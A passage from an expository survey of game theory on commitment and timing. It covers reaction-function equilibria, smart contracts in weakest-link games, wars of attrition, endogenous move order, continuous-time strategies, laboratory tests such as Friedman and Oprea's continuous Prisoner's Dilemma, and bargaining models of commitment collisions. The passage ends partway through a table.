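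The drivers' best responses in Chicken also have two fixed points, which are the game's two unmixed equilibria. Both people in Trip would be glad if someone chose the better fixed point for them, but in Chicken, Ann and Ben disagree about which one is better.

Best responses in Matching Pennies have no fixed point, because Ann wants the coins to match and Ben wants them to differ. If they start with two heads and each keeps responding to the other's last coin, they pass through all four combinations and return to two heads after four rounds.

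Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, give a simple condition that guarantees exactly one fixed point. If arrows run from each player to the players whose actions that player's function depends on, the condition is that nobody can follow the arrows round in a circle.

To see why, suppose Ann will go if Ben goes, Ben will go if Carl goes, and Carl will go in any case. Carl's action determines Ben's, which determines Ann's. In any pattern without circles, at least one person, like Carl, responds to nobody. Once that person's action is known, all the inputs to someone else's function are known, and so on until everyone has an action. If Carl instead goes only if Ann goes, the arrows form a circle, and all three going and all three staying are both fixed points.

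Sequential moves create no circles, because players respond only to those who moved before them. Avoiding circles guarantees a single outcome, but a single outcome is also possible with them. In Cournot's problem, the two firms respond to each other, yet their reaction functions have only one fixed point.

### Games in which the strategies are reaction functions

Howard let only one player respond to the other's action, but the models of Bastianello and Ismail and of Gudmundsson and Hougaard let both players respond. In both models, each player submits a reaction function, for instance to a computer, without knowing the other's. Bastianello and Ismail call a Nash equilibrium in these functions a *conditional strategy equilibrium*, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard call theirs a *reaction-function equilibrium*.

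Checking whether a player gains by changing functions requires a payoff for every pair of functions, including pairs with no fixed point or more than one. The two models assign payoffs in those cases as follows.

| Fixed points | Bastianello and Ismail | Gudmundsson and Hougaard |
|---|---|---|
| One | Players get its payoffs | Players get its payoffs |
| Several, one of which nobody ranks below another | Players get the payoffs of that one | Players get the payoffs of that one |
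| Several, with no common favourite | Everyone gets the worst payoff in the game | Each player counts on a personal favourite, but the pair cannot be an equilibrium |
| None | Everyone gets the worst payoff in the game | Everyone does worse than in any outcome |

With these payoffs, two players who match each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in equilibrium. Their functions have two fixed points, and both players prefer the one where both cooperate, so each gets 3. If Ann changes to "always defect", Ben defects too and she gets 1. If she changes to "reverse", there is no fixed point. Unlike in Howard's solution, both players use the same rule.

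Both papers prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium of this kind, even if nobody randomises. The proofs put the players in an order, as in a sequential game, so that no circle can form. In Matching Pennies, for example, Ann can always show heads while Ben shows the opposite of whatever she shows. She loses a euro, but she would also lose it if she always showed tails. If she tried to match Ben instead, there would be no fixed point, which Gudmundsson and Hougaard treat as worse than losing. They find that in every equilibrium of this game, one player shows a fixed face and the other exploits it.

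That result depends on the penalty for having no fixed point. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder rule, under which the players get the average payoff of the outcomes in dispute. When Ann matches and Ben reverses, all four combinations of coins are in dispute, and the average is 0. Ann would now rather match than show a fixed face and lose. Both players then use their best responses and get 0 on average, as they would by tossing their coins. Matching Pennies has no rule for conditional strategies that fail to produce an outcome, so whoever analyses the game has to add one.

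The papers also prove a *folk theorem*, named after earlier results about what players can sustain in indefinitely repeated games. A player's *maxmin payoff* is the most the player can guarantee by choosing a fixed action, whatever the others do. With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when both get at least their maxmin payoffs. Each player supports such an outcome by promising to do their part if the other does, and threatening to do whatever hurts the other most if not. A player who deviates then gets no more than their maxmin payoff. If a proposed outcome would give a player less than that, the player can do better by committing to the action that guarantees the maxmin payoff.

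In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maxmin payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. In Chicken it is also 1, which a driver can guarantee by swerving, so every outcome except the crash qualifies. In Trip it is 0, so both going and both waiting qualify. If Ann and Ben each submit "always wait", neither gains by changing alone, so the stalemate is still an equilibrium.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that any outcome can be an equilibrium if there are at least four players, or three players with at least three actions each. They choose the functions so that, in every outcome other than the intended one, at least two players' actions conflict with their own functions. A player who changes her function can remove only her own conflict, so she cannot create a new fixed point. No player can move the group to another outcome alone, even if everyone hates the intended one.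 Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction highly artificial.

Bastianello and Ismail respond by asking which outcomes survive when groups of players can change their functions together. They prove that an outcome can survive if at least two players get their highest possible payoffs in it, and give a three-player game in which no outcome survives.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard instead look for *safe* functions, which give the player at least the maxmin payoff whatever actions the others take. "I will go if you go" is safe in Trip because Ann never travels alone. She gets 2 if Ben goes and 0 if he waits. Matching is also safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken, where a driver who matches gets 0 when the other goes straight and would have gotten 1 by swerving.

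Chicken has no equilibrium in safe functions. If Ann's function is safe, she swerves whenever Ben goes straight, so Ben can get 4 by always going straight. If Ben's function is safe, Ann can get 4 in the same way. In such an equilibrium each would therefore have to get at least 4, which is impossible. Gudmundsson and Hougaard give another game with no safe equilibrium. Conditional rules can thus remove the risk of going first in Trip, but in Chicken a driver who wants to deter the other from going straight must risk a crash.

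### Choosing a fixed point by contract

The assumption about common favourites matters most for waiting deadlocks. If Ann and Ben match each other in Trip, both models predict that they will go, because Ann and Ben both prefer that fixed point. Yet two people with the same rules stayed at home every morning. The models assume that someone or something selects the better fixed point, which those two people never reached. Bastianello and Ismail mention a computer, a trusted third party or a common understanding among the players as ways to select it.

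Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running. They apply it to *weakest-link games*, in which several people invest in a joint project and the smallest investment determines what everyone gets out of it. These are larger versions of Trip. Each person does best by matching the smallest investment among the others, because anything above that is wasted. In laboratory experiments, groups have usually failed to coordinate on the highest investment.

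Each person deposits the most they are willing to invest and submits the function "match the smallest investment of the others". A coordinating contract starts from the deposits and applies the functions repeatedly until the investments stop changing. If Ann deposits €100 and Ben deposits €60, Ann's investment falls to €60 and she gets €40 back. If Ben deposits nothing, she gets all her money back. Ann therefore risks nothing by making a large deposit, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard conclude that a large group of strangers could in principle coordinate on their first attempt.

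This works with two people only if the deposits act as ceilings. If the contract gave each person the other's last amount, Ann and Ben would go from 100 and 60 to 60 and 100 and back again, like the travellers who swapped places.

The contract avoids the stalemate by starting with everyone at the highest investment level. If each person's function returns the same or a higher investment when others invest more, each round can only lower the investments or leave them unchanged, so they eventually settle at the highest fixed point. In Trip, such a contract would start with both Ann and Ben going, find that both functions still return "go", and send them off. The same rules kept them at home because each began with what they had already seen the other do, while the contract begins with what they are willing to do.

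This also changes the force of Taylor's objection. His referee had to let one player move after the other, because rules of the same level do not determine an outcome. The coordinating contract accepts rules of the same level and supplies the missing starting point and procedure. The players still have to use the contract and put their money into it, so they no longer choose in isolation as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

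For *public-good games*, which resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If the others contribute 0 and 2, a player contributes 1. Rounding down matters because if everyone rounded up, one person in a large enough group could contribute nothing without lowering anyone else's contribution.

They also simulated 15 billion four-player games. All the functions started as pure free-riding, and mutated copies of the best performers replaced the worst. The functions that emerged were close to the recommended one, at least at the high contributions that occurred most often. But they calculated the payoffs in every game from the highest fixed point. The simulation therefore supports the choice of function when a contract selects the best outcome, but it does not test whether players could find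 that outcome without a contract.

A contract of this kind could also help in Chicken. If both drivers submit "match the other" and the contract starts with both swerving, each gets 3. But Ann does not know what Ben will submit. If she expects him to submit his best response, she does better with "always go straight", which would give her 4. Ben can reason the same way. If both submit "always go straight", the crash is the only fixed point of their functions.

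## Choosing when to move: waiting contests, noisy observation and laboratory tests, 1974 to today

In Chicken, each driver wants to move first, but in many other disputes each side would rather the other did, and who moves first depends only on their patience. Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have studied games in which the players choose when to act.

### Waiting for the other to give in

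Suppose Ann and Ben both claim the same €100. Whoever withdraws first leaves the money to the other, and every day of the dispute costs each of them €10. This is a *war of attrition*, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 to study animals that display at each other until one gives up. The University of Maryland's *War of attrition* lists its assumptions: the animals cannot share the prize, they learn nothing about each other during the contest, and both incur losses until the loser leaves.

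In the stable solution, animals choose their waiting times at random, because any fixed time they all used could be beaten. If every animal waited exactly three days, one that waited slightly longer would win every contest. If every animal waited longer than the prize was worth, one that left at once would do better.

To find it, let *V* be the prize and *c* the cost of waiting per unit of time. If Ann stays for another short time *dt*, it costs her *c dt*. If Ben withdraws at rate *h*, she has a probability *h dt* of winning *V* in that time. Staying and leaving are equally good for her when *hV* = *c*, so Ben must withdraw at rate *c*/*V*. Ann would certainly stay if his rate were higher and would leave immediately if it were lower. The same reasoning gives Ann's rate.

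In the example, each withdraws at a rate of 10 percent a day, however long the dispute has already lasted. Either can end it, so it ends at a rate of 20 percent a day and lasts five days on average. By then each has spent €50 on average, and each wins €100 half the time, so they only break even and together spend as much as the prize is worth. They must break even because Ann is willing to withdraw at the start and get nothing, and all her waiting times are worth the same to her. A higher daily cost shortens the dispute but does not reduce what they spend. *Timing Games* (2026) studies a different contest, in which players pay for each action and compete through its timing, and proves that every symmetric equilibrium also leaves them with zero.

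Ann and Ben's trip becomes a war of attrition if they drop their literal rules and each hopes that the other will set out first. Suppose they can leave at any hour, the trip ends on a fixed date, and the second traveller catches up after a day. Whoever goes first then loses 1 by spending a day alone, and both lose the 2 they would have enjoyed together for each day of delay. Each sets out at a rate of 2 per day, and on average somebody leaves after six hours, so they miss part of the trip but do not stay at home forever.

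*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) allows the payoffs to change over time in almost any way. A player gets *L*(*t*) by giving in first at time *t*, and *F*(*t*) if the other player gives in first at that time. The other player gives in at the rate −*L*′(*t*)/(*F*(*t*) − *L*(*t*)), which is the speed at which the payoff from giving in falls, divided by the advantage of outlasting the other player. With a fixed prize and a constant cost, this rate is again *c*/*V*.

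They also find equilibria without any waiting. If Ben is certain to hold out, Ann should withdraw at once, and if she is going to do that, he loses nothing by planning to hold out. The same is true with the roles reversed, and these two equilibria correspond to the two unmixed equilibria of Chicken. Between them is a range of equilibria in which one of the two withdraws at the start with some probability, and both then give in at the rates above. Knowing the payoffs is therefore not enough to predict whether a dispute will last, or for how long.

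The randomised solution also has the odd property that the player who values the prize more is more likely to give in first. If Ann values the prize at €200 and Ben at €100, Ben must withdraw at 5 percent a day to keep Ann indifferent, while Ann must withdraw at 10 percent to keep Ben indifferent, so she is twice as likely to give in first. Hendricks and colleagues note that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson argued for the equilibria with immediate withdrawal instead. Hendricks and colleagues also show that in most economic applications with a deadline, the randomised equilibria exist only if the two players' payoffs happen to match in a particular way, which is unlikely unless the players are alike. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) challenge the literature's focus on randomised waiting. They let the payoffs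 during the contest fluctuate at random and give the players different payoffs for leaving, and find equilibria in which nobody randomises.

### Choosing early or late

Stackelberg's duopoly had a leader and a follower, but nothing in the market determined which firm led. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, added a stage in which the firms choose when to move. In one version, each firm first announces whether it will set its output early or late. If both choose the same period, neither sees the other's output before setting its own. If they choose different periods, the early firm leads. The profits are those of the duopoly described earlier.

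| Announcing a period | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| A early | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| A late | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Moving early is better for each firm whatever the other does. Both therefore move early, neither sees the other, and nobody leads.

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other version, a firm can move early only by committing to an output, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. If both commit to the leader's output of 6, the price falls to zero.

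| Committing to an output | B commits to 6 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 6 | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| A waits | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

These payoffs have the same order as those in Chicken, and in each of the two unmixed equilibria one firm leads and the other follows. The firms can also choose other outputs, and both committing early to 4 is another equilibrium. Hamilton and Slutsky discard it because waiting is at least as profitable as committing to 4 whatever the rival does, and more profitable if the rival commits to any other output. They therefore predict that one firm will lead, but not which one.

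Firms that compete on price may prefer to follow. Suppose each firm's sales equal 6 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 6 and earn 36. If one leads, it charges 9 because it knows the other will respond with a fairly high price. The follower charges 7.5 and takes some of the leader's customers. The leader earns 40.5 and the follower 56.25. Both earn more than when they choose simultaneously, so if they first announce when they will set their prices, in equilibrium they choose different periods. But each would rather go second, as in a war of attrition.

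Huck, Müller and Normann (2002), in *To Commit or Not to Commit*, tested the version with committed outputs in the laboratory. The predicted leadership was very rare. Participants often chose the outputs of simultaneous play, and sometimes colluded by producing less. A likely reason is that two identical firms have no way to tell which should lead. If both commit to 6, each earns nothing, while a firm that commits to 4 still earns 8 against a rival that commits to 6.

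If there are many possible dates instead of two, the wish to be first can make players move earlier. *Continuous Time Game Theory* (Stinchcombe, 2013) describes a model by Fudenberg and Tirole in which two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt has the market to itself for a while. A firm that was sure of being first would wait until the cost had fallen far enough. Its rival would then do well to adopt just before that date, which gives the first firm a reason to adopt earlier still. This continues until leading is worth no more than following, so the competition to be first uses up the advantage of being first, much as a war of attrition uses up the prize. One firm adopts at that point and the other much later, with each equally likely to be first, as long as the firms would not earn more by both waiting and adopting together.

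Barberà and Gerber (2024), in *On the Endogenous Order of Play in Sequential Games*, set no timetable for moves. In their *games of addition*, any player may act next, and the game ends when nobody wants to add anything. One of their examples fits this story. Ben would like the kitchen painted, preferably by Ann. Ann would rather leave it as it is, but she would rather paint it herself than let Ben do it. Neither wants both of them to paint it.

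If nobody is going to paint, Ben will. If Ben is about to paint, Ann will start before him. But if Ann is going to paint, Ben prefers to leave it to her, and once he holds back, she has no reason to start. Whatever the players expect to happen, one of them has a reason to act differently, and Barberà and Gerber prove that this game has no equilibrium as they define it. They find equilibria for all two-player zero-sum games, and for games such as setting an agenda, where all players have the same actions available and care only about what gets done, not who does it. Their model cannot produce a commitment collision because it rules out simultaneous moves. In an example where each player wants to be the one who acts, and both acting is the worst outcome, either player may act, and the other then does not.

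Waiting also gives people time to think. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models games with a clock, such as chess, in which both players can prepare while one of them considers a move, but only the mover's clock runs. If the mover finds an attack before the opponent has found the defence, it can be best to play at once, before finishing the analysis that would confirm the move is right.

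### Reacting without delay

When Ann and Ben decided every morning whether to travel, there was always a next morning, but on a continuous clock there is no next moment. Between noon and any later time, there are always other moments. Ann therefore can't follow a rule such as "set out at the first moment after Ben does", because there is no first moment after he sets out.

Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, give a pair of rules that no outcome can satisfy. Ann and Ben must each leave at one second after noon if nobody has left yet, and the same applies at half a second, a third, a quarter and so on. If nobody ever leaves, both have broken the rule. If they leave at a third of a second after noon, they have also broken it, because they should already have left at a quarter. The same is true of every other time on the list, because the list has no earliest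 time.

Other rules fit too many outcomes. Suppose Ann is to be on the road at any moment if Ben was on the road at some earlier moment, and Ben has the same rule about Ann. They might stay at home forever, or they might both be at home up to and including noon and on the road at every moment after it. For any moment after noon, there was an earlier moment, also after noon, when the other was already travelling, so neither has broken the rule, and neither went first. They could equally have left at one o'clock or at midnight. Stinchcombe gives a version with a single player, who starts at zero and always plays the highest number played so far.

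Stinchcombe also gives a continuous-time version of the pair of rules in which one player matches and the other reverses. Ann plays 1 if Ben has just been playing 0 for some stretch of time, however short, and otherwise plays 0. Ben plays 1 if Ann has just been playing 1 for some stretch, and otherwise plays 0. Ben cannot play 0 throughout any stretch, because Ann would then be playing 1 during it and he would have to play 1 too. So he must play 1 at some moment in every stretch, and Ann must have been playing 1 just before. But she plays 1 only after he has played 0 throughout some stretch, which he never does. Stinchcombe shows that any course of play breaks at least one of these rules at every moment after the start.

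A minimum reaction time removes these problems. If neither player can respond to anything that happened less than a second ago, their actions in the first second depend only on how they started. Their actions in the next second depend only on the first, and so on, so the rules lead to exactly one outcome. Ann and Ben started at home, so under the copying rule they now stay there, and the waiting deadlock returns.

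Theorists have looked for weaker conditions that have the same effect. In the model of Bergin and MacLeod (1993), a player must keep doing the same thing for some interval after every point in the game, but the interval can vary in length. Kawamori (2022), in *Strategies in Deterministic Totally-Ordered-Time Games*, proves that an even weaker condition is enough. Even a rule with no minimum reaction time can specify exactly when a player moves. In an example from Kamada and Rao, Ann waits for Ben to move and then waits as long again, so if he moves two minutes after the start, she moves at four minutes. Ben may move arbitrarily soon, so Ann's reaction time can be arbitrarily short, but the time of his move always determines the time of hers.

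Without some such restriction, strategies in continuous time may not determine an outcome. In *Trees and extensive forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2008) identified which game trees give every combination of pure strategies a single outcome, and found that decision problems in continuous time do not. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) objects that earlier work on preemption attached payoffs directly to strategies without explaining what the players end up doing.

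Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treated continuous time as an infinitely fine grid of moments. They limited how often a player may move and required that small shifts in the timing of earlier moves not change a player's response. Each equilibrium of the continuous game is then close to an approximate equilibrium of the game played on a sufficiently fine grid. For games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, they predicted that if players can react instantly, full cooperation is the only equilibrium left after one repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

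### The Prisoner's Dilemma at full speed

Economists had two other predictions for this case. Backward induction predicts that both players defect throughout, as it does for any known number of rounds. Bergin and MacLeod's model allows almost any pattern in which each player gets at least the payoff from mutual defection. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) ran the game as an experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

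Each period lasted 60 seconds, and students had a new anonymous partner every period. In the continuous treatment, 38 students could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, saw their partner's switches within a twentieth of a second, and accumulated payoffs as they played. Other sessions, usually with ten students each, divided the 60 seconds into eight stages or allowed only one choice that counted. Each student earned 10 when both cooperated and 0 when cooperating alone. Friedman and Oprea varied the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection. The table gives the median share of time in which both cooperated, after twelve periods of practice.

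| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff when both defect | Continuous | Eight stages | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

The computer chose each student's first action at random, so three quarters of the pairs did not start in mutual cooperation. Of these, 95 percent reached it, and the median pair took 2.9 seconds. Typically one student switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. Switching first risked little, because a student whose partner did not follow could switch back almost at once. Defecting also gained little, because the median partner responded after 0.6 seconds. In nearly half the cases cooperation never broke down, and in the rest it usually lasted until the final three seconds.

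Backward induction did badly here, and Friedman and Oprea explain why by calculating how much a player can lose by ignoring it. Let *x* be the payoff for defecting alone, *y* the payoff when both defect, and *τ* the reaction time as a fraction of the period. A player who cooperates until the other defects, or to the end if the other never does, earns at most (*x* + *y* − 10)*τ* less than the best possible reply would. In the hardest of the four games, with *x* = 18 and *y* = 8, this is 16*τ*. If the reaction time is a hundredth of the period, the player loses at most 0.16 points out of about 10. With eight stages, the reaction time is an eighth of the period and the maximum loss is 2 points, which is enough to make defecting first tempting.

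Friedman and Oprea tested this explanation in three further sessions, dividing the minute into 2 to 60 stages. With 2 or 4 stages, the median pair never established cooperation. The cooperation rate rose as the stages became shorter, and with 60 stages it was close to the rate in continuous time. The formula that predicted these rates assumes a particular family of approximate equilibria, and they say that others exist. Their students could also undo any move in under a second, unlike Schelling's committed drivers.

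People do not react instantly, so this experiment only came close to the conditions that Simon and Stinchcombe had assumed. In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, Calford and Oprea (2017) removed the participants' natural delay from a simple timing game. People then behaved very differently in continuous time than in discrete steps, as the theory predicts. When Calford and Oprea put the delay back, behaviour moved gradually from the continuous-time level to the discrete-time level as the delay grew, although equilibrium theory predicted that in some settings any delay, however short, would make it fall all the way.

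### When the follower sees badly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's move almost perfectly. His answer is easiest to follow in a smaller version of the duopoly, in which firm A can produce only 6 or 4 and firm B only 3 or 4.

| Small duopoly | B produces 3 | B produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A produces 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| A produces 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

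If B sees A's output perfectly, B responds to 6 with 3 and to 4 with 4, so A produces 6. Now suppose B instead gets a report of A's output, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred.

A always producing 6 is no longer an equilibrium. If it were, B would be certain that A had produced 6, so it would treat a report of 4 as an error and still produce 3. A could then produce 4 instead and earn 20. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to produce 4, just as they would if B saw nothing. This holds for any error rate above zero, so even the slightest noise seems to remove the whole advantage of moving first.

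Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the advantage survives if the firms may randomise. In the small duopoly, suppose A produces 6 with probability 99 percent and 4 otherwise. B produces 3 after a report of 6. A report of 4 is now equally likely to be true or false, because A produces 4 exactly as often as the report is wrong. B then earns the same on average from producing 3 or 4, and it produces 4 about 51 percent of the time, which is just enough to make A indifferent between its two outputs. A earns 17.97 on average, almost the 18 it would earn as a leader whom B sees perfectly.

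B takes the reports into account because a report of 4 is occasionally true. In this example, the solution works for error rates of up to one in five. In a third equilibrium, A produces 6 only one time in a hundred, so van Damme and Hurkens needed an additional argument for why players would choose the equilibrium close to leadership. Their reply depends on two firms randomising in exactly the right proportions although neither gains anything by doing so, while Bagwell's conclusion requires a follower so sure of the leader's choice that no report could change its mind.

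In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested a game similar to Bagwell's example in the laboratory, varying the quality of the second mover's signal. They first ran three versions, and the published paper reports four. Among experienced players, they found no support for Bagwell's prediction that the advantage of moving first would vanish, and some support for the equilibrium close to leadership. Bagwell's theorem still holds for players who never randomise and are certain of each other's strategies, but a firm whose commitment is slightly hard to see need not lose the advantage of moving first.

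### Earlier moves that nobody sees

In standard theory, the order of two moves makes no difference if the second mover learns nothing about the first move. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer suggested that people may nevertheless treat a move they know has already happened much as if they had seen it. In 2004 Weber, Camerer and Knez turned this idea into a rule for choosing between equilibria. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes the rule as using backward induction to find the outcome that would occur if the second player could see the first move. If that outcome is also an equilibrium of the real game, players are expected to reach it. Otherwise, the order of moves is expected to make no difference.

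In Chicken, the rule predicts that the first driver to choose goes straight and the second swerves, even if the second doesn't see the first's choice. In Trip, it predicts that both people go. In Stackelberg's duopoly, it predicts no change, because the leader's output of 6 is not a best response to the follower's 3.

The best-known evidence is a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. When participants chose simultaneously, their behaviour approached the mixed equilibrium, in which they often choose differently. When one chose first, they tended to settle on that player's favourite, even though the second player could not see the choice. Capra and colleagues report similar findings from other games with several equilibria, including the weakest-link games that Weber, Camerer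 and Knez studied. Knowing who chose first seems to give players a shared expectation that such games otherwise lack. Two drivers who cannot see each other might therefore avoid a crash because both know who decided first.

The order of moves has less predictable effects in games with only one equilibrium. Capra, Holt and Lin tested two such games, each in two versions. Participants made one paid decision in each of the four versions, without learning any results in between.

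In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, but the person who made it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. If the first mover imagined that the second could see her claim, she would expect him to undercut her whatever she claimed, so she should claim 8. Instead, first movers claimed less than second movers, averaging 5.57 compared with 6.14, and 37 percent of first movers made the equilibrium claim, compared with 15 percent of second movers.

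The rule of Weber, Camerer and Knez failed here because it predicts no difference. The broader idea that people act as if the other player could see them also failed, because it predicts a change in the opposite direction. Moving first seems to have made people think harder about what the other player would do. An earlier hide-and-seek experiment by Penczynski also found more sophisticated play when players moved one after the other without seeing each other's moves.

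The second test was a trust game, in which an investor decides how much to invest and a trustee decides how much to return. The order of moves made no significant difference to either amount. Weber, Camerer and Knez had found only modest effects of order in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse. Capra and colleagues suggest that in such games people care more about how they treat each other than about who has already moved.

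## When both sides commit at once: bargaining models, 1982 to 2025

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal account of the commitment collisions that Schelling had described. In the model, both sides announce demands at the same time, and neither knows how much it would lose by backing down.

### Demands that may prove hard to withdraw

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies Crawford's model. Ann and Ben each demand a share of a pie of size 1. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each gets their demand plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each privately learns the penalty for backing down. With probability *q* this penalty exceeds the value of the whole pie, so the player is stuck with the demand. Otherwise it is zero. Both then choose simultaneously whether to stick to their demand or accept what the other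 has left them. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, each gets what the other left, and they share the rest.

Such costs can come from an audience. Dutta's example is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither side could tell which way public opinion would go. Hazare then attracted so many supporters that he would have lost his credibility by retreating, and the government backed down.

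Demands of half each do not last if commitments rarely hold. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and Ben demands 0.5. Ann gets 0.5 if she also demands 0.5. If she demands 0.6, there are four possibilities.

| Who is stuck | Probability | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Ben | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0 |

Her average is 0.528, so she does better with the larger demand. Ben can reason the same way. In one equilibrium, both demand 0.6 and reach an impasse 4 percent of the time, so each gets 0.48 on average.

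Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse when *q*, the probability that a commitment holds, is below one half. At higher *q*, the players can usually also settle on compatible demands, because demanding too much is more likely to leave both with nothing. But an equilibrium with impasse still exists, and impasse becomes more likely in it as *q* rises. At *q* = 0.9, both players demand 0.95 of the pie, and it is lost 81 percent of the time.

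### Betting that the other side's commitment fails

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models commitments that hold or fail by chance alone. Each player can attempt one at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. For example, a country in climate talks might base its demand on its emissions per person and lose that justification when new measurements come out.

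Suppose anyone who attempts a commitment claims the whole pie. If only one player's commitment succeeds, that player gets everything. If both succeed, neither player gets anything, and if neither player is bound, they split the pie equally. At *q* = 0.9, the average payoffs before subtracting the cost of attempting are as follows.

| *q* = 0.9 | Ben attempts | Ben stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann attempts | 0.095, 0.095 | 0.95, 0.05 |
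| Ann stays flexible | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If Ben attempts to commit and Ann does too, she takes the whole pie with probability 0.09, when her attempt succeeds and his fails, and half with probability 0.01, when both fail. Attempting is therefore worth 0.095 to her. If she stays flexible, she gets half the pie when Ben's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.05. Attempting is better as long as it costs less than 0.045, and by a wider margin if Ben stays flexible. So both attempt, and they end in conflict with probability *q*², or 0.81. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each would get 0.5 if neither attempted.

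The cost of attempting has to be small compared with the chance of failure. Against a rival who attempts, Ann gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2 by attempting too. At *q* = 0.99 this is just under 0.005 of the pie, so a cost of 0.01 of the pie would make her stay flexible.

When commitments never fail, Ann should stay flexible if Ben is sure to attempt one, because she gets nothing either way and saves the cost of an attempt. If Ben is sure to stay flexible, she should claim everything. The game is now Chicken, with two pure-strategy equilibria in which one side takes the whole pie. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, conclude that when both sides can bind themselves irrevocably at a low cost, the only alternative to costly conflict is for one of them to have authority over the other.

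The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player attempts to commit with probability 1 − 2*c*, where *c* is the cost. If *c* is 0.01, each attempts 98 percent of the time and they lose the pie in 96 percent of their meetings. Perfectly reliable commitments therefore prevent conflict only if both players know which of them will give in.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) explains why a more modest demand is no safer than demanding everything when commitments are certain to hold. Nobody pays to commit to half or less, because staying flexible does at least as well at no cost. If Ben commits, he therefore demands more than half, which would clash with a demand of 0.7 from Ann just as it would with a demand for everything. Against a flexible Ben, Ann would get 0.7 by demanding 0.7. If she demanded everything 70 percent of the time and otherwise stayed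 flexible, she would get 0.85 on average and pay for a commitment less often.

### When a larger demand makes the other side stand firm

In a preliminary version of the 2011 paper, Dutta objects to commitments that fail by chance. A high cost of retreating, for example, could force a player to stick to a demand, but it is harder to see what would force a player to back down whatever the other does. If both commitments fail and Ben is about to concede, Ann would rather insist on her demand. The objection is weaker where a failed commitment returns both sides to ordinary negotiation, in which neither can insist on everything.

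Other models let players know the cost of backing down beforehand and make it rise with the amount they concede. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, showed that under certain assumptions this gives a single equilibrium, in which a player whose concessions cost more gets a larger share. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, combined such costs with Crawford's two stages.

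In this version, the players never lose the pie if they do not randomise their demands. If both stuck to incompatible demands, either could have done better by demanding only what the other had left unclaimed. If one conceded, that player could have avoided the cost of conceding by demanding less at the start. In Crawford's model, the players do not know these costs when they make their demands, so a demand that later leads to an impasse may still have been a good choice when it was made.

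The costs also limit how unequal the division can be. Suppose each player loses one unit for every unit conceded, and Ann demands 0.8 and Ben 0.2. If Ben raises his demand to 0.45, the total is 0.25 too high, so whoever concedes loses 0.25. Ann's large demand leaves Ben only 0.2, so conceding would give him 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and he sticks to his demand. Ann concedes because she would still get 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3.

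If Ann had demanded 0.6 and Ben 0.4, Ben could not have done this. He would have had to demand more than 0.8 to make himself unwilling to concede, and Ann would then have preferred an impasse to accepting. With these costs, each player's share can be anything from one third to two thirds. If Ben's costs are twice as high as Ann's, his share is between one half and three quarters.

To find out what causes impasse when the costs are uncertain, Dutta's 2011 paper varies the assumptions about them.

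| Cost of backing down | Who learns it after the demands | Is impasse possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or prohibitive, drawn separately | Each player learns their own | Yes, and unavoidable if *q* is below one half |
| Zero or prohibitive, drawn separately | Both learn both | Yes, and unavoidable if *q* is below one half |
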